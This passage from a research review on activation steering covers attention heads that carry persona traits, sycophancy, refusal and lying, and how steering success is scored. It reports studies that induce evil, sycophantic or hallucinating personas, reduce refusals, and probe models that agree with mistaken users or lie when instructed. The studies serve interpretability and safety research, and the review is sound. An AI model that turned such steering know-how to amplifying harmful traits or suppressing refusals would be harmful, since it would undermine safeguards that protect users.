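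The knockouts don't have this problem. With a system prompt asking for the trait, the researchers zeroed high-scoring heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 of Qwen, one after another, and the trait scores fell sharply. Zeroing random heads, or high-scoring heads in two layers where steering had done little, barely changed the scores. Similar knockouts in Llama gave similar results.

This is good evidence that the high-scoring heads help turn a system prompt into a persona. But the full sequence of knockouts covered heads in three layers, so the evidence applies to a somewhat larger group than the three heads used for steering.

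### Steering three heads, a whole layer or the residual stream

Strong steering can make a model express a trait but also make its replies incoherent. Standard benchmarks largely failed to detect this, so Izawa and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence. They then compared how much of a trait steering at each site could produce while the replies stayed coherent.

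For a coherence level $c$, let $t(c)$ be the highest trait score among all settings with a coherence of at least $c$. The overall score is the average of $t(c)$ from $c = 80$ up to $c_{\max}$, the highest level that every site can reach:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{c_{\max} - 80}\int_{80}^{c_{\max}} t(c)\,dc$$

Suppose $c_{\max}$ is 95 and one site has three settings, with trait scores of 30, 60 and 90 and coherence of 95, 88 and 60. The third setting is excluded because its coherence is below 80. The best trait score is 60 for coherence levels from 80 to 88 and 30 for levels from 88 to 95, so the average is $(8 \times 60 + 7 \times 30)/15 = 46$.

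The next table shows how well steering at each site could bring out a trait when the system prompt asked for the opposite. It uses a stricter version of the score from the paper's appendix, which gives lower numbers. "Residual" means steering the residual stream just after the attention layer, which on average worked better than steering it after the feed-forward layer.

| Trait | Qwen, three heads | Qwen, attention output | Qwen, residual | Llama, three heads | Llama, attention output | Llama, residual |
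|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 2.3 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Sycophantic | 31.5 | 24.5 | 19.9 | 23.0 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| Hallucinating | 59.8 | 45.3 | 42.8 | 25.6 | 24.9 | 33.0 |
| Humorous | 40.8 | 13.3 | 12.4 | 47.1 | 8.7 | 20.1 |
| Loser | 9.5 | 5.4 | 8.5 | 23.2 | 24.9 | 20.5 |
| Passionate | 92.8 | 91.6 | 92.2 | 93.1 | 78.1 | 90.5 |

Steering three heads was best in nine of the twelve cases, but its advantage depended heavily on the trait. It made a large difference for humour. Passionate replies were easy to produce by steering at almost any site, and no steering site made either model both evil and coherent.

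Steering the heads worked even better for suppressing a trait that the system prompt had asked for, scoring highest on all six traits in both models. A higher suppression score means less of the trait. In Llama, the heads averaged 91.8, compared with 70.8 for the whole attention output and 63.0 for the residual stream. In Qwen, the averages were 87.6, 75.8 and 79.4, respectively.

Izawa and colleagues think steering the residual stream does more damage because it amplifies information from every earlier layer. The comparison with the attention output is more specific, because both methods steer the same layer and differ only in whether the vector includes the other heads. Each of those heads contributes little to the persona but can still add something unrelated to it.

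Including the heads that write against the persona vector in the steering generally made the results worse, although the researchers had expected these heads to help keep the text coherent. For suppressing evil in Llama, including them lowered the score from 99.8 to 9.4.

A control that steers three randomly chosen heads in the same layer would be useful, but this comparison lacks one. Steering fewer heads may preserve coherence no matter which heads they are, although random heads would probably produce much less of the trait.

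### Unrelated directions inside a head

A difference-in-means vector contains every average difference between the two sets of examples, including unwanted ones. People who compared replies from Izawa and colleagues' experiments noticed that incoherent ones often had whole words in capitals and no line breaks, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas. If the heads that make a reply passionate also write the signal for capitals, choosing those heads does not separate passion from capitals.

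*LocUS*, published in September 2026, argues on these grounds that choosing heads is not enough. Its method also restricts what the steering vector can contain, using the model's own vocabulary:

1. Compare word frequencies in examples with and without the property, such as toxic and harmless replies. Keep the 70 most characteristic words on each side.
2. Look up each word's direction in the model's final matrix. Writing along this direction makes the word more likely.
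3. For each head, find the 50 directions that together best reconstruct its outputs on a set of examples.
4. Keep the heads that these directions reconstruct unusually well, meaning more than two standard deviations above the average head.
5. In each of these heads, choose 20 directions and remove the part of the steering vector that lies outside them.

The measure of reconstruction in steps 3 and 4 is the explained-variance ratio. If $Y$ holds a head's outputs and $\hat{Y}$ their reconstruction from word directions, it is

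$$e = 1 - \frac{\lVert Y - \hat{Y} \rVert^2}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

Suppose a head writes (3, 4) and the word directions cover only the second coordinate. The best reconstruction is (0, 4), which leaves (3, 0) unexplained, so $e = 1 - 9/25 = 0.64$. If the head's steering vector is (5, 2), the last step keeps only (0, 2).

This method ranks heads by how strongly they write words connected with the property, not by how well a probe can detect the property. Like the other geometric methods, it can miss an early head that affects the output only through later layers.

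The real ratios are much lower than 0.64. For film reviews in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, the top head had a ratio of 0.111, so about nine tenths of its output lay outside the word directions. Its five leading words were "film", "movie", "shows", "story" and "series", although the aim was to change sentiment. The second head's words, such as "terrible" and "wonderful", fit that aim much better. Words that merely reflect the topic of the examples can therefore get into the dictionary and affect the choice of heads, which is the kind of contamination the method is meant to prevent. However, a person can edit the word list more easily than a probe.

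#### Earlier attempts to separate directions

Two 2025 papers used something close to this kind of restriction, although *LocUS* describes it as entirely absent from earlier steering work. In *DRESSing Up LLM*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) made Qwen1.5-14B-Chat answer in the style of Shakespeare or of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. GPT-4 rewrote each stylised answer in ordinary language, so the two versions differed only in style. The researchers chose heads with probes, then used singular value decomposition to find the few directions accounting for most of the difference between versions, and steered only along those.

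Restricting the directions slightly raised a combined score for style, meaning and fluency, from 21.8 with inference-time intervention to 23.8 for the Chinese novel and from 25.5 to 26.9 for Shakespeare. Adjusting the steering strength at every token helped more, raising the scores to 29.1 and 28.9.

The probes could detect style in every layer, but this may not conflict with finding it in one. They read each head's output at the end of a finished answer, when the style is already visible in the text, so many heads' outputs could reflect the style even if those heads didn't produce it.

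*Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025) addresses heads that affect both style and truthfulness. The style and truthfulness directions in these heads were not close to perpendicular, so the method separates them before steering.

### How well LocUS steers

The researchers compared LocUS with difference-in-means steering at every layer, heads chosen by probes, and style modulation heads. They tried to reduce toxic replies, turn film reviews negative and reduce sycophancy. The sycophancy data came from the same collection of persona prompts that Izawa and colleagues used. Results for the first two tests below are percentages, and the third is scored from 0 to 100. Lower is better on all three.

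| Test and model | Unsteered | Every layer | Probe heads | Style modulation heads | LocUS, heads only | Full LocUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, Mistral-7B | 23.7 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Toxic, DeepSeek-7B | 24.1 | 4.2 | 33.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Toxic, Llama-8B | 13.2 | 2.8 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Positive, Mistral-7B | 63.0 | 25.4 | 44.4 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Positive, DeepSeek-7B | 65.8 | 36.5 | 20.2 | 45.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
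| Positive, Llama-8B | 67.5 | 31.8 | 18.5 | 51.8 | 7.0 | 11.9 |
| Sycophancy, Mistral-7B | 66.5 | 61.5 | 58.5 | 68.0 | 59.3 | 52.0 |
| Sycophancy, DeepSeek-7B | 57.0 | 41.5 | 37.4 | 53.4 | 31.5 | 14.9 |
| Sycophancy, Llama-8B | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 82.2 | 83.8 |

Full LocUS beat steering every layer in eight of the nine cases, using at most about 5 per cent of the heads. Most of the gain came from the choice of heads, since the version that only chooses heads beat steering every layer in all nine. Restricting the directions as well improved five results and worsened four, although the paper mentions only one of the four. It also raised MMLU scores in six cases, by less than one percentage point each. So the evidence that the directions need restricting too is fairly weak for toxicity and sentiment, and stronger for sycophancy in two of the models.

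In the largest improvement, restricting the directions cut DeepSeek's sycophancy score from 31.5 to 14.9, but it also raised perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 12.7 to 20.4. Perplexity without steering was 10.7. For each method, the researchers had chosen the most effective strength that kept perplexity below twice its normal value and MMLU close to normal. LocUS came much nearer to the perplexity limit than most of its rivals, so the gap between them would probably be smaller at equal perplexity.

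The loss of fluency is unsurprising because the method enlarges its vectors until the total change roughly matches that of steering every layer, but concentrates that change in a few directions in a few dozen heads.

#### The disagreement over Llama

*LocUS* reports that no method reduced sycophancy in Llama, and treats this as a failure of difference-in-means steering in general. But Izawa and colleagues suppressed sycophancy in the same model with a difference in means at three heads, reaching 90.6 out of 100 on their stricter score. When *LocUS* applied that approach, sycophancy fell only from 80.9 to 80.2.

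Izawa and colleagues built their vectors by averaging activations over the tokens of the reply, while *LocUS* averaged over the prompt. The judges and the limits on steering strength also differed. Running both versions of the vector at the same three heads would show which of these differences matters. Until someone does that, the *LocUS* figures are doubtful evidence of how well style modulation heads work.

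#### New data and a larger model

LocUS also transferred to new data. When the researchers took the word list, heads and vectors for toxicity from human-written internet comments, it still cut toxic replies by 75 to 99 per cent in the three models, compared with 60 to 89 per cent for steering every layer with the same data. In DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model, LocUS selected about 3 per cent of the heads and again did better than steering every layer on all three tests.

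### What the shared heads may carry

The simplest explanation for the shared heads is that they pass on any instruction in the system prompt about the model's manner. Izawa and colleagues used system prompts to elicit all six traits. Each trait prompt began by naming the trait, as in "You are a Humorous assistant", while the comparison prompts all began "You are a helpful assistant". Every contrast therefore included a switch from the default assistant to an unusual character, and a head that responds to this switch would score highly for all six traits.

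Head 10 in layer 22 of Gemma-2-9B, one of the hub heads for sycophancy, may be an example. It responded almost identically to all three sycophantic personas, so *Gotta Catch them all* describes it as the closest thing in the attention layers to a general "engage with this persona" gate.

Adding the humour vector at the style modulation heads made replies more humorous even when the system prompt forbade jokes, so the vector must contain something about humour, not only a signal that some persona is present. Several traits could share the same heads, but the heads could write something different for each one. Comparing humorous replies with passionate ones would test this, because it would cancel anything common to all personas. If the same heads still scored highly, they would be carrying the differences between traits as well.

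These heads don't seem to carry every kind of instruction. Zeroing the high-scoring heads in layers 20 and 15 of Qwen did not lower its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions such as word limits. Those instructions come from the user and concern the form of the answer, so the result doesn't show whether the heads respond to manner in particular or to system prompts in general.

This matters for sycophancy, which often needs no system prompt. A model can give in when a user asks "are you sure?" The heads that Genadi and colleagues steered attended to the user's disagreement, and heads that pass on a persona might have little to do with this kind of sycophancy. One could test this by steering Izawa and colleagues' three heads in Llama while a user challenges its correct answers.

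The verse task is a useful comparison because it also depends on a system prompt but involves no character. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues similarly describe verse as highly localised to a small set of heads, but they steered dozens of heads where Izawa and colleagues steered three. They also used different models and steered at the prompt instead of during the reply, so neither the heads nor their numbers are directly comparable.

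Computing contribution scores for verse and prose in Qwen2.5-7B would show whether heads 3, 5 and 28 are involved. If they ranked highly, they would be more likely to carry style in general than character. LocUS would suit this test less well because it works only when a property shows up in word choice, and a poem can use the same words as prose.

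## How steering success is scored

Whether a set of heads appears to control a behaviour depends partly on how researchers score the model's replies. Suppose steering makes a model answer a question about planting roses with "I'm sorry, but gardening can be dangerous. If you still want to try, start by digging a hole." The model hasn't really refused, because it still gives instructions. But a program that searches for apologies would count the reply as a refusal, and a judge comparing it with the unsteered reply would probably find it more hesitant.

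### Three scores for every reply

For generative causal mediation, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge. It gave each reply separate scores for the target behaviour (the concept score), relevance and fluency.

| Score | What the judge assesses | Scale | Needed for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept: refusal | The steered reply shows more hesitation than the unsteered one | 1–5 | 5 |
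| Concept: sycophancy | The steered reply suggests more improvements or points out more flaws than the unsteered one | 1–5 | 5 |
| Concept: verse | The reply is in verse | 1–5 | 5 |
| Relevance | The reply is on the topic of the request | 0–2 | 2 |
| Fluency | The reply reads naturally | 0–2 | 2 |

The relevance and fluency scales come from AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025. They found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations into more interpretable parts.

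Requiring full marks on all three scores excludes failures that a concept score alone would miss, such as a poem on the wrong subject. But the scoring instructions exclude coherence and informativeness from relevance, and completeness and coherence with the wider context from fluency. No score covers accuracy either, so a fluent, on-topic reply can pass even if it is false or contradicts itself.

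The relevance score may also penalise refusals that don't mention what the request was about. If the question is about roses, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" may score lower than a refusal that mentions roses. The score could therefore favour heads that copy the object of the request into the reply.

The concept questions for refusal and sycophancy compare the steered reply with the unsteered one, so a small shift can count as a success. If the unsteered reply contains no hesitation, one cautious sentence may be enough for the judge to strongly agree that the steered reply contains more. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that several of their refusals express hesitation and then answer the question, as in the rose example. The verse question is about the steered reply alone, which makes its success rates easier to interpret.

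#### Agreement with a human annotator

To check the judge, one person labelled about 200 replies for each of the five questions. The judge agreed with these labels 82 to 95 per cent of the time, and 87 per cent on average. The table also gives Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Question | Agreement | κ | Judge's passes that the annotator accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
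| Relevance | 89% | 0.79 | at least 98% |
| Fluency | 82% | 0.65 | about 93% |
| Refusal | 84% | 0.68 | about 73% |
| Sycophancy | 82% | 0.65 | about 72% |
| Verse | 95% | 0.91 | about 93% |

The last column is not in the paper, but one can work it out from the published F1 scores. If $TP$ is the number of replies that both the judge and the annotator passed, and $D$ is the number on which they disagreed, then

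$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + D}$$

For refusal, 84 per cent agreement on 200 replies means 32 disagreements. Combined with an F1 score of 0.82, this implies that the judge and the annotator both labelled about 73 replies as refusals ($TP$). The sample contained 100 positive and 100 negative replies, presumably according to the judge's labels, since the annotator had not yet labelled anything. If so, the annotator disagreed with about 27 of the judge's 100 positive labels and about 5 of its 100 negative labels.

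At these rates, if 90 per cent of replies passed the judge's refusal question, the annotator would accept only about 66 per cent (0.9 × 73 + 0.1 × 5). With only one annotator, we can't tell whether the judge was lenient or the annotator strict. This disagreement affects every method of choosing heads, so it casts more doubt on the success rates than on the ranking of the methods.

### Matching words and phrases

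Earlier studies of refusal, including those by Arditi et al. and Zhao et al., searched replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "I cannot". This takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time. However, it counts an apology followed by help as a refusal, and it misses refusals that use other phrases.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tried phrase counting and report that their measure is more conservative. Part of the difference may come from its fluency and relevance requirements rather than better detection of refusals. For example, a response that repeated "I'm sorry" fifty times would count as a refusal under phrase counting but should fail the fluency requirement.

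Scoring replies by matching words can understate sycophancy instead of exaggerating it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then challenged their answers. A model that gives in may write "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus". A program that searches for the correct answer, "Mars", would mark this reply as correct.

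Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore judged which answer the model finally settled on. This changed 134 of 772 labels for Qwen and 170 of 792 for Llama, and raised the measured rate of giving in by about 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama. The first attempt at this also had a matching error. The program that read the judge's verdicts searched for "CORRECT", which also appears in "INCORRECT", so a 1.5-billion-parameter model seemed to have answered every trivia question correctly.

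### Incoherence that benchmarks miss

A steered model can also express the right behaviour in text that makes little sense. Izawa and colleagues used a coherence score that covers clarity, confusion and made-up information. They compared it with three standard measures while steering the residual stream with increasing strength.

MMLU scores fell by at most 0.5 per cent for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the replies had already become incoherent. Scores on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval fell modestly, but coherence collapsed at weaker steering. Perplexity, measured by giving the steered text to the unsteered model, had no clear relationship with coherence. In Qwen2.5-7B, amplifying and suppressing a trait raised perplexity about equally, although amplifying damaged coherence much more. In Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity followed coherence more closely.

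The MMLU scores probably stayed stable because multiple-choice answers are very short. A model can pick the right letter before small errors build up, but still become incoherent when it writes several paragraphs. Perplexity can miss repetition, because a repeated phrase becomes easy to predict.

A stable MMLU score is weak evidence that steering has not damaged a model's writing, although scores fell in the generative causal mediation experiments.

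Longer text can also reveal factual errors. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries. Steering changed the intended properties, but strong steering consistently led to repetition and invented facts. The relevance and fluency scores in generative causal mediation should catch much of the repetition, but text containing an invented fact could still score well on both.

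### Whether steering follows the meaning or the letter

Many steering studies measure success by the probability the model gives to an answer's letter in a multiple-choice question. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) warned that such results may depend on the answer's position or the choice of token. It also reported that, on several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

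In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the letters after building the vector. Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer.

Difference-in-means vectors were built in the residual stream from prompts where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Each vector was then kept fixed while the letters were reassigned. Suppose a vector was built to steer from taboo (A) towards expected (C), and A now means expected. The vector should favour A if it encodes the meaning, but still favour C if it encodes the letter.

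The table averages results for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each figure is how much steering changes the log-probability of the target answer relative to that of the answer steered away from, minus the change caused by random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A / B / C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
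| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The two explanations predict the same result with the original letters, so a standard test could not be used to distinguish them. After every relabelling, the shift towards the original letter was larger.

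The vectors still seem to carry some meaning. If steering only raised one letter and lowered another by the same amount, the last column would average zero in the three rows where two labels swap places, and about −1.5 in the last two rows. The actual figures are all at or above these levels.

Another test also varied the order of the options and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. An option's letter mattered more than its position in every model, but in Qwen its meaning mattered more than its letter.

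The signal came mostly from the options. When Gao and colleagues built the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen any options, the letter effect almost disappeared.

#### Heads chosen by probes

The same problem affected steering through attention heads. Gao and colleagues chose heads by probe accuracy, as in inference-time intervention, and kept the three models in which steering had worked on validation data with the original letters. On average, steering shifted answers more towards the letter than towards the intended meaning under all five relabellings, and it shifted them towards the intended meaning at all under only two.

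On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, steering again favoured the answer's letter over its meaning on average. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether an action is bad, ok or good, steering favoured the meaning under all five relabellings. Steering depth could explain part of this difference, because the researchers steered three of the four models at earlier layers for Social Chemistry 101, and the letter effect on NormBank was also weaker at earlier layers.

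*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) tests steering on rules that a model already applies correctly, and reports that apparent repairs to reasoning are often just a bias towards one label. Generative causal mediation avoids this problem because it scores full replies, which have no answer letters. The risk is greater for sycophancy heads found with multiple-choice questions. The label-swapped run that Chen, Ying and colleagues used helps guard against it.

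#### Multiple choice against open replies

Gao and colleagues also took published steering vectors for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B and compared two-option questions with open replies. Three language models scored 918 replies on a scale from 0 to 10, and their scores had a correlation of 0.93 with human scores.

The refusal vector greatly raised the score on the two-option questions but produced no clear change in open replies (−0.13 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the score on the two-option questions but made open replies 1.11 points more sycophantic. Someone using only the two-option questions would have reached the wrong conclusion about both vectors.

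### Testing agreement with true statements

A model that disagrees with everything would look free of sycophancy on any test in which the user is always wrong. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, checked for this by presenting both sides of 25 topics to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For example, the user says the Earth is flat in one conversation and round in another. The prompt told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and to answer "YES" or "NO" before explaining its view.

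On seven topics, such as cats versus dogs, the model agreed with both sides more than 60 per cent of the time. Buchan built a vector from the average difference between disagreeing and agreeing, then added it to the residual stream at layer 8. Agreement on these topics started at 93 per cent and fell by 89 per cent. Agreement with true statements that started at a similar level, 96 per cent, fell by 14 per cent. Agreement with all the true statements, including that the Earth is round, fell by 20 per cent.

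The vector therefore affected sycophantic agreement much more than factual agreement, but it did not affect sycophancy alone. A random vector produced a much smaller gap between the two. The selectivity ratios of Vennemeyer and colleagues could not rule out this kind of general effect.

How much steering reduced agreement with true statements depended on the prompt. With half the steering strength, agreement fell by only 3 per cent in the casual conversation. When the prompt just asked whether the model agreed with a statement, agreement fell from 100 to 70 per cent. This neutral prompt also removed almost all the sycophancy without any steering, so for these topics changing the prompt worked better than the vector.

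Buchan also found that the lower of a topic's two agreement rates predicted how much steering would affect it, with a correlation of 0.84 on 12 new topics. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a rate that is already low can't fall much further.

The study is small, with only six topics of settled scientific fact in the main test. Steering barely worked on Mistral-7B, so Buchan could not repeat the comparison there. The study also didn't test attention heads. In the residual stream, the two kinds of agreement occupied largely different directions, but the steering vector overlapped about equally with both. Buchan suggests that individual heads might separate them better. This could be tested by steering the heads that Genadi and colleagues found while presenting both sides of each topic.

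### Checking for a usable direction

A well-chosen measure can still give a misleading result if researchers test a vector on the examples they used to build it. Aamir and Bin Adil examined this with their trivia questions. After a correct first answer, Qwen switched to a wrong one in 41.8 per cent of cases and Llama in 43.1 per cent. Llama also dropped its answer without settling on another in 8.2 per cent of cases, compared with 1.4 per cent for Qwen.

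The models had similar totals but differed in which challenge made them switch more often. After "Are you sure?", Qwen switched more often than Llama (49.7 against 37.8 per cent). When the user said the answer was upsetting, Llama switched more often (52.4 against 37.7 per cent). A test with only one kind of challenge could therefore rank either model as more likely to switch.

Aamir and Bin Adil then asked whether the residual stream just before the reply showed that the model was about to give in. They scored a difference-in-means direction by AUROC, the chance that a random case of giving in scores higher than a random case of holding firm. Guessing gives 0.5. Their protocol had four parts:

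1. Build the direction without any examples from the question being tested, since examples from the same question are nearly identical.
2. Shuffle the labels within each question 20 times and repeat the analysis, to see what scores meaningless labels produce.
3. Run the same analysis on something certain to be present, in this case whether the prompt contains a challenge at all.
4. Accept the direction only if its AUROC is at least 0.70 and more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. They set this rule in advance.

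In a pilot with 52 examples from Qwen, the direction scored 0.81 on the examples used to build it but only 0.53 on new questions. The activations had 1,536 numbers each, so with so few examples it was easy to find a direction that separated them by chance. The full results were:

| Model | Same examples | New questions | Threshold from shuffled labels | Presence of a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
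| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.62 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.71 | 0.548 | 0.581 | 1.000 |

Neither direction scored close to 0.70. Qwen's slightly exceeded the shuffled threshold, but its score comes from the best of 28 layers. The shuffled scores averaged 0.504, which suggests that the researchers did not pick the best layer again for each shuffle, so the small excess may be due to chance.

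The method scored perfectly at detecting a challenge, but a challenge adds text, which is easy to detect. The score is therefore weaker evidence that the method works on less obvious signals.

Aamir and Bin Adil planned to intervene on the direction only if it passed, so they never tested whether it could change the models' behaviour. A direction that predicts behaviour poorly may still affect it. They also studied only the residual stream of two very small models, and note that attention heads may be a better place to look.

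The protocol would be useful for the 50-pair datasets in generative causal mediation. Researchers could choose the heads and build the vectors from 40 pairs, then measure success on the other 10, rotating until every pair had been used for testing. Repeating this with the original and contrasting labels shuffled would show how often steering succeeds by chance.

### What each measure catches and misses

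| Behaviour | Measure | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Counting phrases | Stock apologies and statements of inability | Refusals in other words, and help that follows an apology |
| Refusal | Comparative judge | Hesitation in any wording | Whether the model still answers |
| Refusal | Probability of a refusing option | Small changes in preference | Whether the model refuses in an open reply |
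| Sycophancy | Comparative judge | Harsher feedback | Whether the criticism is fair |
| Sycophancy | Correct answers that become wrong | Giving in on facts | Flattery, and disagreement with users who are right |
| Sycophancy | Both sides of a topic | Lost agreement with true statements | Flattery and biased feedback |
| Style | Judge asked whether the reply is in verse | Clear changes of form | False or contradictory content |
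| Style | Trait and coherence scores | Strength of a persona, and replies that fall apart | Unwanted changes that leave the text coherent |
| All three | MMLU | Lost knowledge | Long replies that fall apart |
| All three | Perplexity | Improbable wording | Repetition and fluent falsehoods |
| All three, in multiple-choice tests | Relabelled answers | Steering towards a letter instead of a meaning | Effects on open replies |
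| All three | New questions and shuffled labels | Directions that fit only the original examples | Whether steering along the direction works |

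## What steering one behaviour does to others

Steering can change the target behaviour as intended and also change behaviours that nobody measured. For example, a vector that makes a model less sycophantic might also make it refuse more often or get more facts right. A side effect is any change in a behaviour other than the target. Two behaviours share heads if the same heads matter for both, and they share a direction if one vector changes both. A side effect may come from a shared direction, but steering also causes side effects when it is strong enough to disturb the whole model.

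### Truthfulness and sycophancy

A model that abandons a correct answer says something false, so truthfulness and sycophancy might well depend on the same heads. Genadi and colleagues tested this in Gemma-3-4B by comparing their sycophancy probes with probes that separate true answers from false ones, like those used in inference-time intervention. The two sets of top 32 heads had about ten heads (32 per cent) in common, while two random sets of 32 from the model's 272 heads would share about four.

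The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 within the same head. The sign is negative, as expected, because one direction points towards sycophancy and the other towards truth. The similarity is weak but probably not due to chance, because two random directions in a head of this size would usually have a similarity between about −0.12 and 0.12.

Steering along the truthful direction made both first and second answers more accurate, but the model gave up correct answers about as often as before. Steering against sycophancy reduced these reversals and barely changed accuracy. Genadi and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms govern the two behaviours. This is plausible, but the fall in Gemma's reversal rate was small enough to be due to chance. The paper also doesn't report steering against sycophancy at the truthfulness heads, or towards truthfulness at the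 sycophancy heads, so we can't tell whether the difference came from the heads or the directions.

### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

Pandey found a much larger overlap in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The study used trivia questions and compared three pairs of prompts:

- **Sycophancy:** the user proposes an answer and asks "Am I correct?" The answer is wrong in one prompt and right in the other.
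- **Judging statements:** the model has to say whether a statement is true or false. The statement is false in one prompt and true in the other.
- **Instructed lying:** one prompt tells the model to lie, and the other tells it to be honest.

Pandey calls the second task "factual lying", although the model is judging statements, not telling lies.

Each head's score is the length of the difference between what it writes, on average, in the two versions. For sycophancy, with $\bar{o}_i$ for the average vector that head $i$ adds to the residual stream, it is

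$$w_i = \lVert \bar{o}_i^{\,\text{wrong}} - \bar{o}_i^{\,\text{right}} \rVert$$

In a model with $N$ heads, Pandey kept the top $\sqrt{N}$ (rounded up) for each task, so that two random sets of that size would share about one head. The table covers the seven models that Pandey tested on all three tasks.

| Model | Heads kept per task | Sycophancy and judging statements | Sycophancy and instructed lying |
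|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 15 | 13 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 24 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 23 | 20 |
| Phi-4 | 40 | 16 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72 | 51 | 26 |

Across all twelve models, 40 to 87 per cent of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for judging statements, with a median of 67 per cent.

However, the score ignores direction, so a head can rank highly on both tasks even if it writes something different for each. Heads with large outputs may also rank highly on almost any task. Pandey tested for this with unrelated contrasts of sentiment and topic, which shared 4 to 7 times as many heads with sycophancy as chance would predict. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap with sycophancy was 12 times chance for judging whether statements are correct, but only 5.5 times for instructed lying, which is no better than the unrelated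 tasks. The evidence for shared heads is therefore much stronger for judging correctness than for lying, at least in that model.

The overlap varies more between models when heads are ranked by activation patching. Pandey ranked heads this way in three of the smaller models and compared the top 15 for sycophancy with the top 15 for judging statements. Gemma-2-2B had 10 in common, Qwen2.5-1.5B had 11, and Llama-3.1-8B had only 3. Three is still well above the 0.2 expected by chance, but when Llama's heads were ranked by the length of their output vectors, the two tasks shared 21 of the top 32. Many of those 21 heads may produce large outputs on both tasks without much effect on either answer.

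The heads write in partly similar directions for sycophancy and for judging statements. In six models, the average cosine similarity between a head's directions for the two tasks, taken over each model's 20 most important heads, ranged from 0.43 to 0.81 and was highest in Gemma-2-2B. In each of the other five models, at least one of the 20 heads wrote in somewhat opposite directions for the two tasks.

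#### Truth or opinion?

Chen and colleagues object that Pandey's heads probably track truth rather than the user's opinion. The user states an opinion in both sycophancy prompts, so any part of a head's output that comes only from the presence of an opinion cancels out in the subtraction.

Knockouts in Gemma-2-2B support the objection. When Pandey zeroed the 13 shared heads, sycophancy rose from 28 to 81 per cent, whereas knocking out the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found in other models reduced sycophancy. A head that signals an error should help the model resist a mistaken user, so removing it should make the model agree more. Pandey offers a similar interpretation, that the models detect the error but agree anyway.

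A training experiment also suggests that the shared signal does not cause sycophancy. Pandey trained Mistral-7B to disagree with mistaken users, which cut sycophancy from 28 to 2 per cent. A probe built to detect wrong opinions detected false statements almost as well after this training (AUROC 0.836) as before it (0.844). If the shared signal caused the sycophancy, it would probably have changed more.

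The knockout results vary between models, though. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the shared heads *lowered* sycophancy by 61 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages had no clear effect, perhaps because other heads in a model of that size can perform the same function.

Pandey also reports that the knockouts left the models' factual knowledge intact. Accuracy at judging statements went from 69 to 70 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. Qwen3-8B stayed at 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing, so it had no accuracy above chance to lose. The Gemma result is more convincing, although a true-or-false test might not detect a general shift towards answering "yes". Presenting both sides of each question, as Buchan did, would show whether the model also agrees more with users who are right.

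Pandey then tested opinions that have no correct answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza." Many of the same heads ranked highly again, but the direction for agreeing with these opinions was nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual errors. Zeroing the heads common to all three tasks pushed Gemma-2-2B slightly towards agreement and Llama-3.3-70B slightly away from it. These heads could be useful places to steer several behaviours, but adding a single vector or zeroing the heads would not affect each behaviour in the same way.

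#### Why the two overlaps differ

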